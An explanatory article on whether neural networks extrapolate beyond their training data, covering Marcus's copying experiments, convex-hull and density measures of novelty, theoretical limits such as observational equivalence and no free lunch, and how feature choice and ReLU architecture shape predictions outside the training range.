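# Can neural networks extrapolate beyond their training data, and can fine-tuning repair badly learned patterns?

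## What it means to go beyond the training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the correct outputs and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained network returns an output for any input in the right format, even one very different from the training examples. The problem of extrapolation is whether the output for such an input is correct.

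The psychologist Gary Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, studied the problem with a simple copying task. The network received a string of ten binary digits and had to output the same string. When Marcus trained a small network on all 1,024 strings, it mastered them. He then trained it only on even numbers, the strings that end in 0, and tested it on odd ones. Given ten ones, the network returned nine ones and a zero. Changing the size of the network, the speed of training or the order of the examples made no difference. When Marcus informally asked adults about a shorter version, they consistently copied the final 1.

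In arithmetic terms, the network's function returned x if x was even and x − 1 if x was odd. This function fits every training example as well as copying does. The last output digit is never 1 in the training data, so the network's answer is a defensible induction, as Marcus says, though people make a different one.

The cause lies in the training rule. Backpropagation, the standard method, changes the weight on a connection by

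change in weight = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activation of the sending unit.

The last input digit was 0 in every training example. Because a weight's update is proportional to its input, the weights leading out of that input kept their random starting values. Each output unit's error signal also depends only on that unit's own target, so what nine output units learn about copying does not transfer to the tenth.

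Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, reran the task with five-digit strings, using 16 even numbers for training and 16 odd numbers for testing. They compared a fully connected network, in which every input-output pair has its own weight, with a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. Both got all the even numbers right. On the odd numbers, the fully connected network averaged 12% accuracy over 100 runs, and the convolutional network averaged 100%. The 12% presumably comes from runs in which the untouched weight happened to start large enough. The fully connected network could have represented the correct function, since it can compute everything the convolutional one can. The two differ in inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the same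 data equally well.

*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) uses a symmetry argument to prove that a wide class of learning algorithms has a limit similar to that of Marcus's network. If every valid word in a language is the same letter written twice, and Y and Z never occur in the training words, then swapping Y and Z in second position leaves the training data unchanged but turns the valid word YY into the invalid YZ. An algorithm whose results do not depend on such a swap must rate the two words alike, so it cannot have learned the rule.

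### Support, hull and manifold

The support of a training distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. In Marcus's even-number experiment, the support is the 512 strings that end in 0. Extrapolation here means prediction on inputs outside the support. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that whether a model can generalise to changed conditions depends strongly on whether the change extends the support. Success outside the support requires suitable restrictions on the functions the learner may choose from.

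Other authors count a point as beyond the training data if it lies outside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every training point. The hull of two points is the segment between them, and the hull of three points is a triangle. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the hull.

A point can lie inside one boundary and outside the other. If training inputs come from the ranges 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, the value 1.5 is inside the hull but outside the support. The reverse can happen with Marcus's strings, which are corners of a ten-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube is a weighted average of the other corners, so an even number missing by chance from the training sample would be outside the sample's hull but still inside the support. Most test points in high-dimensional data also lie outside the hull of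 the training data.

A third notion is the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface near which real data seem to lie within the space of all possible inputs. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, illustrates it with the positions of mobile phones in three-dimensional space, which fall on the curved two-dimensional surface of the Earth. The centre of the Earth is a weighted average of phone positions, so it is well inside their convex hull, but there are no phones there. Researchers commonly assume that photographs and other natural data have a similar structure, since almost every random grid of coloured pixels looks like static.

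Test inputs are in distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out of distribution otherwise. A change from the training distribution to a different test distribution is called distribution shift, and it has two basic forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each stays the same. In concept shift, the right answer itself changes, as the price of a given house does after ten years of inflation. In a well-known case of distribution shift, an image classifier failed on cows at the beach because it had learned to rely on background features such as grass. Such a shift can stay within the support of the training distribution. If one training cow in ten thousand stood on sand, a test set full of beach cows is out of distribution, even though every image in it had a nonzero probability of appearing in training. Marcus's odd numbers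 are a harder case.

### Four ways an input can be new

*A value beyond the trained range.* A network fitted to y = 2x for x between 0 and 10 might be given x = 50. Marcus cites a 1997 experiment by DeLosh and colleagues on linear, exponential and quadratic functions, in which people continued the curves past the range they had practised but a network did not do so adequately. Whether a network can extrapolate depends heavily on how the input is encoded. Marcus (2003) points out in *Relations between Variables* that a network copies every number if it has a single input unit that holds the number itself, joined to a single linear output unit by a weight of 1. In that encoding, 7 is a point between 6 and 8, whereas in binary its last digit is 1, which no even number's is.

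An input can go beyond the training data by being longer than any training example, as when a network that has learned to copy strings of up to ten digits receives a string of twelve. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) treats this as the prototypical example of distribution shift, because the training inputs have some maximum length no matter how densely one samples them.

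One way to go beyond the training data is to combine known parts in a new way. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, a reply to Marcus, Elman trained a network to predict the next word of simple sentences. In the 1,000-sentence training set, "boy" occurred as a subject but never as an object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network gave "boy" little weight as a continuation of "the girl talks to". After 10,000, it predicted "boy" as an acceptable object. Elman traced the change to the network's representations, the internal activations that encode its input. "Boy" had appeared before the same verbs as "girl" and "Bob", so its representation came to resemble theirs, and the network treated it similarly. Strictly, Elman's grammar could generate the missing sentences, so they were in the support of the training distribution and only absent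 from the sample.

In Marcus's case, the new inputs differ from the training data in a direction that never varied during training. Ord calls this hyperpolation. His definitions use the affine hull of the data, which is the endless line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that runs through the training points. Interpolation stays inside the convex hull, extrapolation leaves the convex hull but stays in the affine hull, and hyperpolation leaves both. In Marcus's example, the even numbers all lie in the flat slice of the cube where the last digit is 0, and every odd number lies off that slice.

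Data from a slice of a space can reveal something about the rest of it. In Ord's example, measurements along a line follow cos(√(x² + 400)). Because 400 is 20², we can replace it with y² to get cos(√(x² + y²)), a pattern of circular ripples whose cross-section 20 units from the centre is the original curve. This is a good guess because the whole pattern is simpler than the slice. Infinitely many other surfaces pass through the same curve, and the easiest to construct does not vary with y at all.

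Marcus's network, in effect, learned the simpler function. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) explains formally why a learner might do this. With each binary digit written as +1 or −1, the function can be written as a polynomial. Copying a digit requires a term of degree one, but if the digit never varies in training, a constant, which has degree zero, fits just as well. The lowest-degree function that fits the data therefore behaves as though that digit always had its training value. In the paper's experiments, transformers, the type of network behind current language models, showed a bias toward such low-degree functions.

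These categories overlap. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) treats a short input as a long one whose remaining coordinates stay fixed, so longer inputs vary coordinates that were constant in training. The distinctions still explain how Marcus and Elman could both be right. Elman thought it unremarkable that networks fail on wholly new features, because kittens reared without horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them. Marcus answered that Elman's success involved words already familiar from training, and so had no bearing on rules under which each new input needs its own new output, such as completing "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

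### How current models are trained

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest training stage, trains the network to do this on an enormous body of text and produces the base model. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, narrower dataset, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers instead of imitating given ones, a scoring procedure assigns them rewards, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more probable. A correct answer can be rewarded only if the model generates it, so RL depends a good deal on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to correct answers.

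Every training run also involves chance, because a random number called the seed fixes the network's initial weights and the order of its data. In Marcus's "blicket" test, which word the network predicted strongly, if any, depended on the initial weights. Two runs can give the same predictions on the training data but different ones elsewhere, so a single run is weak evidence about behaviour outside the support.

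Transformers have the copying problem too. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that a simplified transformer fails to copy symbols absent from its training data when its embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens, are long. A small change to the architecture fixes this, but Lazić, Fowl and colleagues found in *To See the Unseen* (2026) that the change is not enough by itself when a problem contains several unseen symbols. They trained small transformers on logic puzzles of the form "if A then B" and held 100 tokens out of training. The vectors for those tokens collapsed towards a single vector, which left the symbols almost indistinguishable. This happened because weight decay, a routine part of training that pulls weights towards zero, keeps shrinking the differences between unseen tokens, and the training data do almost nothing to push them apart.

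Reasoning reliably with new symbols required combining three measures: a built-in shortcut for copying, training data with many different symbols, and freezing or periodically resetting the embeddings. Lazić and colleagues also found the collapse in Gemma 3, a family of openly released language models with 99 tokens reserved for later use. Those tokens were a poor starting point for fine-tuning.

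### Badly learned patterns

Addition makes a convenient illustration. Imagine a network trained on sums of two-digit numbers, none of which involves a carry from both columns. The network might learn three separate rules:

- with no carry, add each column;
- with a carry from the units, add each column and put one more in the tens;
- with a carry from the tens, add each column and write a 1 in front.

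The network gets every training sum right but fails on 57 + 68, which carries twice. Its rule for a units carry gives 25 and its rule for a tens carry gives 115, but the answer is 125. The network has a badly learned pattern (informally, a "wonky" one), meaning a computation that gives right outputs on the training data but does not follow the rule behind them, so it goes wrong elsewhere. Measuring accuracy on the training sums, or on new sums of the same kind, cannot reveal this problem.

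Does a network extrapolate correctly outside the support of its training data? If not, will further training on some of the failed cases correct the others? For example, someone who noticed the error above could fine-tune the network on sums that carry twice. The network might then replace its three rules with proper carrying, or it might just add a fourth rule for two-digit sums with two carries and still fail on three-digit sums.

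Marcus's early experiments addressed the second question on a small scale, with discouraging results. He trained a network to copy all ten-digit strings, both even and odd, and confirmed that it had mastered the last digit. He then trained the same network to reverse strings, using only even numbers, and it failed to reverse odd ones. Its training on the last digit in the copying task did not transfer to the new task.

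In another test, a network trained on sentences such as "John loves Mary" and "John loves Susan" rated Mary and Susan about equally likely to follow the invented phrase "John blickets". Marcus then trained it on "John blickets Susan" alone. The network now predicted Susan more strongly and Mary less strongly, although a person who heard that sentence would, if anything, find "John blickets Mary" more acceptable than before. The extra training had therefore worsened a prediction that was right before. How training on one case affects another depends on which weights the two share. In Mitchell and Bowers's convolutional network, all positions use the same weights, so a correction learned at one digit applies to the others.

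## Geometric measurements of whether test data lie inside the training data

A point is in the convex hull of the training data if it is a weighted average of training points. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can test this. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) defined interpolation as falling inside the hull and extrapolation as falling outside it. They concluded that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions, so networks that do well on new images must be extrapolating.

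This conclusion holds only under their definition. Their test images came from the same source as their training images, so the result does not show that networks give correct answers outside the support.

### Why new points fall outside the hull

Suppose a training set has 1,000 points, each with 1,000 independent continuous coordinates, and we draw one more point from the same distribution. On any one coordinate, each of the 1,001 values is equally likely to be the largest, and likewise the smallest. The new value is therefore within the observed range with probability 999/1001. The probability that this happens on all 1,000 coordinates is

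(999/1001)^1000 ≈ 0.135.

A new point usually falls within the training data's range on almost every coordinate but outside it on one or two. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, so a point that is out of range on even one coordinate is outside the hull. Therefore, 0.135 is an upper bound on the probability that the new point is inside.

The actual probability in this example is zero, for a reason that Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) give in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*. Two points span a line, three span a plane, and 1,000 span a flat space of at most 999 dimensions. That space has no volume within 1,000 dimensions, so a new point almost surely falls outside it. When dimensions outnumber samples, the hull test classifies practically every new point as outside, and Barbiero and colleagues call the test "ultimately useless".

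In high dimensions, collecting more data does little to bring new points inside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988). As they state it, when the number of dimensions d is large, a new point is almost surely outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely inside if N is above that threshold. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10^13 points.

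This threshold is in fact far too low. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that the probability of landing inside approaches e^(−x) when the sample size grows as

N = (d/2x)^(d/2).

For d = 100 and a probability of one half (x ≈ 0.69), this is about 10^93 points. The smaller threshold is instead roughly the number of points one can draw before any of them lands inside the hull of the others. The correction strengthens the argument of Balestriero and colleagues.

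The number of points needed also depends on the shape of the data. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid showed in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* that the hull of randomly chosen corners of a d-dimensional cube fills almost none of the cube when fewer than about 1.213^d corners are chosen, and almost all of it when more are. For d = 100, the threshold is only about 240 million corners. All these results describe the limit of very large d, so the figures for 100 dimensions are rough.

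### Measurements on images

Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured directly how many test images lie inside the training hull. From each image in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs), they kept either a central patch or a shrunken copy of the whole. As they kept more pixel values, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially, and it became negligible well before they reached full images. Restoring the full images cannot raise the share found for patches, because any weighted average of training images that reproduces a whole test image also reproduces every patch of it.

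They then repeated the test on the representations of ResNet18, an image classifier that encodes each image as 512 numbers, using 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers chosen at random. For comparison, they also tested random projections, in which each number is a random weighted sum of the pixels.

| Test images inside the training hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
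| MNIST, pretrained ResNet18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR, pretrained ResNet18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet, pretrained ResNet18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 30 numbers per image, more MNIST digits fell inside the hull under the learned representation than under a random projection, but fewer photographs did. Using all 512 numbers could only lower the shares of images inside the hull for ResNet18.

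Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of training examples needed to surround a new one depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data manifold, not on the manifold's own dimension. So even if photographs lie near a surface of only a few dozen dimensions, a moderate number of them may not be enough to surround a new one.

A circle shows why. It is a one-dimensional curve, but it spans a two-dimensional plane. The convex hull of any finite set of points on the circle is a polygon, and every other point on the circle lies outside it, however close that point is to those in the set.

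Balestriero and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations. When the data lay on a one-dimensional path that wound through more and more dimensions, the number of samples needed to keep the same chance of a new point landing inside the training data grew exponentially with the number of dimensions spanned. It stayed the same when the data filled a four-dimensional flat space within larger and larger surrounding spaces.

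### Distance predicts errors better than the hull

The circle also shows a weakness in using the hull as a definition, because whether a point is inside the hull depends on how we describe the points. If we describe each point by its angle instead of its position in the plane, a new point between two training points is inside the hull. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) makes this argument about the representations inside networks.

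Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and the ten-class CIFAR-10, then examined the last hidden layer before the output, which had 128 units. A second network, an autoencoder, learned to compress the 128 activations into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The classifier was about as accurate with the reconstructions as with the real activations, even when the autoencoder used only eight numbers or, in some cases, four. In these compressed coordinates, nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, about half were. The more accurate networks needed fewer numbers.

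Both sets of measurements can be right, because a nonlinear change of coordinates can move a point from outside the hull to inside it. Bonnasse-Gahot's shares are also high partly because they were measured in so few dimensions. A random projection to ten numbers, which involves no learning, already puts more than 80% of test images inside the hull. The finding that the classifiers needed so few numbers to keep their accuracy is more informative than the high shares.

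In the 16-number case, about half the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the effects of hull membership and distance directly. He fitted a regression that used both to predict whether the network classified an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was the main predictor, while the effect of hull membership varied across networks and datasets. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more prone to error, and images just outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly. The exception, for some measures of distance, was a set of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 that performed poorly overall.

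Hull membership does help predict performance somewhat in other settings. Barbiero and colleagues tested three standard methods, none of them neural networks, on 109 datasets with 2 to 3,758 input features. Average F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.82, 0.85 and 0.88 for test points inside the hull, and 0.78, 0.76 and 0.82 for those outside. However, Bonnasse-Gahot found that points inside the hull also tend to be closer to training points, and Barbiero and colleagues' comparison does not separate the two effects.

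For raw images and other high-dimensional inputs, the hull test cannot predict which test points a network will get right, because nearly all test points are outside the hull. In Marcus's copying task, unseen even numbers and odd numbers are also all outside the hull, but a network may well copy the even ones correctly and the odd ones incorrectly.

### Measuring how densely the training data cover a region

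*Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (Zeni, Anelli and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in machine learning models of materials, which predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. When each atom's surroundings were summarised with two numbers, every test point was inside the training hull. With 10 to 20 numbers, almost none were, and a notable group of the exceptions were exact copies of training points. The models were most accurate when they used enough numbers to put most test points outside the hull.

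Zeni and colleagues proposed measuring how densely the training data cover the area around a test point:

density = (k − 1) / (M × V),

where M is the number of training points and V is the volume of the smallest ball around the test point that contains its k nearest training points. Average errors in the predicted forces rose as this density fell. The models were linear, and the exact relationship varied with the material and the way the researchers encoded it. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review, likewise warns that in high dimensions the hull test labels most points as out of distribution.

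Another method, kernel density estimation, places a small smooth bump on every training point and adds up the bumps' heights at the test point. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends it because it can mark out several separate regions. A density estimate can also exclude empty space inside the hull, such as the centre of the Earth in Ord's phone example. According to *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024), a density cut-off chosen during development accurately predicted where a model's errors would be worse than those of a naive model.

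Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, used density to check whether tests that seemed difficult really were. They built more than 700 tasks, each withholding a whole group of materials from training, such as all those containing a particular element. They scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A neural network scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tasks that withheld an element, and a simpler method based on decision trees did so on 68%.

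Most of the withheld materials lay in regions that the training data covered well, partly because the input features described elements by properties such as electronegativity, which place a missing element among similar ones. When Li and colleagues withheld magnesium, 76% of the test materials were in well-covered regions, compared with only 13% when they withheld oxygen. The network's R² was above 0.9 for some of the well-covered oxygen compounds but close to 0 for the rest.

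Density also helped explain when more training data would be useful. On well-covered test sets, errors fell as the training set grew. But on hydrogen compounds withheld from training, the error increased fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials, as the network increasingly overestimated the compounds' energies.

Li and colleagues calculated density on a two-dimensional map of the representations, which loses information. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that eight methods for making such maps can make points appear inside the hull when they are not. Density may be distorted less, since these methods are designed to keep neighbouring points together. But Li and colleagues found that density predicted errors well only on average, and some materials in dense regions still had large errors.

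### When distance is misleading

A network's representation can discard the feature that makes an input new. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies nearest-neighbour distance in classifiers whose representations vary almost entirely in the few directions that separate their classes. It proves that if new inputs resemble familiar ones in those directions, their distances to the training data have nearly the same distribution as those of familiar inputs. The two distributions differ by at most about 4τ², where τ² bounds the variation in all other directions. If that variation is tiny, nearest-neighbour distance cannot be used to tell new inputs from familiar ones.

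For example, a version of Marcus's network whose representation ignored the last digit would encode 1111111111 and 1111111110 identically. If 1111111110 were in the training data, 1111111111 would be at distance zero from a training example, even though the network would copy 1111111111 incorrectly.

A test point can also be far from the training data when those data are enough to determine its answer. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exactness at Inference* with a radial chirp, a pattern of circular ripples whose spacing changes with distance from the centre. For 56.3% of the test points far from the training data, a model that had recovered the exact rule could determine the answer from the training data alone. Distance-based measures rated these points as the most uncertain.

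The model that succeeded chose from a set of candidate rules that included the right one. Rocha and colleagues also tested ensembles, which are groups of networks whose disagreement is meant to signal uncertainty. The ensembles were confidently wrong at the same points. A warning based on distance from the training data would therefore have been correct for the networks but wrong for the model that had the rule.

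## What theory says about predictions beyond the data

Training data cannot determine a function's values outside the region they cover unless the learner starts with a list of candidate rules, as the successful model did on the radial chirp. Without such a list, functions that agree on the data can disagree everywhere else.

For example, the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

is a standard approximation to sin x. Between −π and π, the two never differ by more than about 0.007. At x = 3π, sin x is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Someone whose measurements all come from the range −π to π, each with a little random error, could easily mistake one function for the other.

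### A limit on every learner

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, work out how often any method can tell such functions apart. They call two functions observationally equivalent, to within ε, if their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is at most ε. Suppose the truth is one of two such functions, and a learner has n measurements whose random errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Whatever method the learner uses to choose between the functions, there is at least one of them for which its probability of choosing correctly is no more than

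Φ(√n × ε / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The formula is easiest to understand when the two functions differ by exactly ε at every training input. Averaging over n measurements shrinks the random error to σ/√n. The best method picks the function that the measurements are closer to on average, and it fails only if the random error shifts that average more than ε/2 toward the other function. The probability of avoiding this is Φ((ε/2)/(σ/√n)), which is the formula above. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method can do better when the difference varies from input to input.

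With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives a limit of Φ(0.5), or 69%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. With 10,000 measurements, the limit rises to Φ(5), which is above 99.9999%, so it barely restricts what a method can achieve. The limit applies to every method that uses only data from the training range, including cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

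If two functions differ at all within the training range, enough data can distinguish them, though halving the difference quadruples the number of measurements a learner needs. If they agree exactly on the training range, ε is 0 and the limit is Φ(0), or 50%, however large n is. It is easy to construct such a pair by taking any function and adding a term that is zero up to the edge of the training range and rises after it. The two candidate functions in Marcus's copying task also agree exactly on the training range, so no quantity of even numbers can distinguish them.

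A network can still extrapolate correctly. A learner that always chooses the sine is right whenever the true function is the sine. The theorem only rules out a learner that would also be reliably right when the true function is the polynomial. When several functions fit the data, correct extrapolation depends on an assumption that does not come from the data.

Instead of making an assumption, one can take a few measurements outside the training range. If the two functions separate at a rate r past the edge of that range, their root-mean-square difference reaches ε over a strip of width √3 × ε / r. For ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the strip is about 0.17 wide.

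Aguilar and colleagues tried this on data from a sine wave, with four candidate models. In 300 trials, cross-validation chose the correct model, built from sines and cosines, 244 times and a polynomial 56 times. Choosing the model with the lowest error on a narrow strip just outside the training range gave the correct one all 300 times. The data were good enough that the theoretical limit ruled out nothing, so the 56 mistakes were due to cross-validation. The strip method's success in every trial also depended on the correct model being among the four candidates.

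### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, is the best-known argument that learning requires assumptions. Suppose a function assigns "yes" or "no" to each input, and every possible assignment is equally likely. Among the assignments that fit the training data, exactly half give "yes" for any particular unseen input. So on average, every learner is right half the time on unseen inputs.

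This theorem describes a world without patterns, in which even filling a gap between two training points is hopeless. The usual reply is that the real world has patterns, and in particular that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Aguilar and colleagues argue that this justifies interpolation but not extrapolation. The sine and the polynomial are both smooth and have short formulas. If we have measurements at 0.9 and 1.1, smoothness greatly narrows the possible values at x = 1, but barely narrows those at x = 9.

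A more specific assumption can still break the tie. In the workshop paper *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) propose preferring functions that satisfy simpler differential equations, measuring simplicity by the number of bits needed to write the equation down. The sine function satisfies a very short one, y″ = −y. Their rule is a version of Occam's razor, like Ord's preference for circular ripples, and it fails whenever the true function is the more complicated candidate.

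### Features that make extrapolation possible

Aguilar and colleagues also used the sine wave to measure how much the right assumption improves extrapolation. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 units on exact values of sin x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. They expressed errors as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a model that always answered 0 would have an error of 100%. The network's error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. An otherwise identical network given sin x and cos x instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges.

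They ran the same comparison on two pretrained models without changing any weights. TabPFN makes predictions from tables of data, and TimesFM forecasts time series.

| Error between π and 3π | Input is x | Inputs are sin x and cos x |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

The new features work because they repeat every 2π. The test input 7 and the training input 0.717 differ by almost exactly 2π, so a network that receives only their sines and cosines gets nearly the same values for both. Although every test input x is outside the training support, its features are within the support of the training features.

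The researchers chose features with exactly the right period, and one of the two features was the answer itself. The experiment therefore shows that a correct assumption helps, but not that a network can find one. In a related test with several periodic inputs, features whose frequency was 10% too low gave a root-mean-square error of 0.258 outside the training range, compared with 0.008 for the exact features and 0.554 for the raw inputs. Inside the training range, the slightly wrong features had the lower error (0.004 against 0.008), so choosing between the two sets by accuracy on familiar data would have selected the wrong one.

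TimesFM did fairly well on raw values, presumably because its pretraining data contained many repeating series. Its success depended on the same kind of assumption. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values from the polynomial instead, it still continued them as a sine wave. Its forecast was within 9.5% of the sine, but its error against the polynomial was 99.8%. A method that fits polynomials continued the polynomial perfectly, but its error on the sine wave was above 9,999%.

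### When the right features are not enough

Aguilar and colleagues argue that, to extrapolate, a model must receive correct features and also be able to continue the pattern they reveal.

One experiment used the functions x² and 4^(x−1), which both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2 and stay close in between. At x = 10, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. The training data were noisy values of x² between 1 and 2, and the test range was 2 to 10. Taking logarithms of x and y turns x² into a straight line, since log y = 2 log x. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% in the test range. A neural network trained on the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, hardly better than the 85.1% it had without them.

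Logarithms compress the test range but, unlike sines and cosines, do not map it back into the training range. The training values of log x ran from 0 to 0.69 and the test values from 0.69 to 2.30, so the network still had to extrapolate. Linear regression succeeded because it can only fit straight lines. The same restriction made it fail when the data came from 4^(x−1), and the regression on logarithms still continued them approximately as x², with an error of 99.8%.

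The opposite mismatch occurred with the function sin x × cos 2x, which equals (sin 3x − sin x)/2. Aguilar and colleagues supplied sines and cosines of x and 2x. Linear regression had an error of about 82% outside the training range, because no weighted sum of those four features produces sin 3x. A neural network can in effect multiply features together, and its error was 2.5%.

Real data gave a similar result to the logarithm experiment. Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to orbit its star to the size of its orbit and the mass of the star. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, then predicted the orbital periods of 481 planets farther out. The error was 79.0% for a network with raw inputs, 60.9% for a network with logarithms, and 3.8% for linear regression with logarithms. The regression's exponents,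 1.493 and −0.493, nearly matched the law's 1.5 and −0.5.

The training data must also cover the space of features. In the test with d periodic inputs, the number of examples needed grew roughly as 4^d, so eight inputs needed about 65,000. Supplying the right features for only some of the inputs could be worse than supplying none. With four interacting inputs, partial features gave errors of 0.503 to 0.599, compared with 0.353 for raw inputs.

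A network may fail to learn the right features even when it is able to. Aguilar and colleagues built sequences in which the correct label depended only on the position within a repeating cycle. Networks that received the sine and cosine of the position, with the right period, mislabeled at most about 0.2% of later positions. Other networks could adjust the period of their sines and cosines during training, so they could have learned the right solution, but they did not do so reliably.

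It is less clear what counts as a correct feature in photographs. Aguilar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on images from another, which stained its samples differently. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised the score at the new hospital from 0.754 to 0.984. Standardising the colours of each image, with no model of the dyes, raised it to 0.987. The classifier needed a correction for the differences in staining, but that correction did not have to be based on the physics of the dyes.

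### How networks continue by default

Without special features, a network's predictions outside the support of the training data depend on its architecture and its training. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) discusses a theorem by Pedro Domingos that describes part of this dependence. If a network is trained by gradient descent, the standard method, its output at a new input is approximately the untrained network's output plus a contribution from each training example. The size of each contribution depends on a measure of similarity between that example and the new input.

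Domingos concluded that networks should do well near their training data but that there is no reason to expect them to do well farther away. The theorem alone does not establish this. For instance, if the measure of similarity is the product of two numbers, it grows with distance, and the model can continue a straight line perfectly at any distance. Extrapolation therefore depends on the form of the similarity measure, which differs between architectures.

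Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In a network with one input and one layer of these units, each unit contributes a line with one bend. The network's output is the sum of these lines, so it is a straight line beyond the last bend.

This argument shows only that the predictions eventually become straight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that this happens quickly. They prove that along any ray from the origin, the slope of a two-layer ReLU network's predictions approaches a fixed value, and that the distance needed to get within δ of it is proportional to 1/δ. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various sizes and depths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above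 0.99. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, extend the theorem to deeper networks.

Suppose a ReLU network fits y = x² well for x between −1 and 1. At the right-hand edge, the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network continues at that slope, its prediction at x = 3 is

1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5,

but the correct answer is 9. At x = 10, it predicts 19 instead of 100. These figures are idealised, because the slope of a real network depends on its training data and need not match the slope of the curve at the edge. But no choice of slope makes a straight line follow x² for long. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks also failed to extrapolate cosines and square roots.

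A ReLU network can extrapolate a linear function exactly, but only with suitable training data. Xu and colleagues prove that the idealised network converges to the right linear function if the support of the training distribution contains a connected region with points in every direction from the origin. With d inputs, as few as 2d examples can be enough if there is one on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes.

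Linear regression can learn a linear function of d inputs from only d independent examples because the same slope applies everywhere, but a ReLU network can use different slopes in different directions. If all the training examples of y = x have positive x, a single ReLU unit can fit them perfectly and still output 0 for every negative x. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks extrapolated linear functions well when the training data covered all directions, but did much worse when some inputs were always positive or when one input never changed. Marcus's copying task resembles the case where one input never changes, because its function is also linear and the last digit is always 0 in the training data.

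Networks with tanh units instead level off for large inputs. The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so when the input is large enough, every unit that depends on it almost stops changing. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that a tanh network with a single number as input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input goes to infinity in either direction. The same holds for networks with sigmoid units, which have a similar shape.

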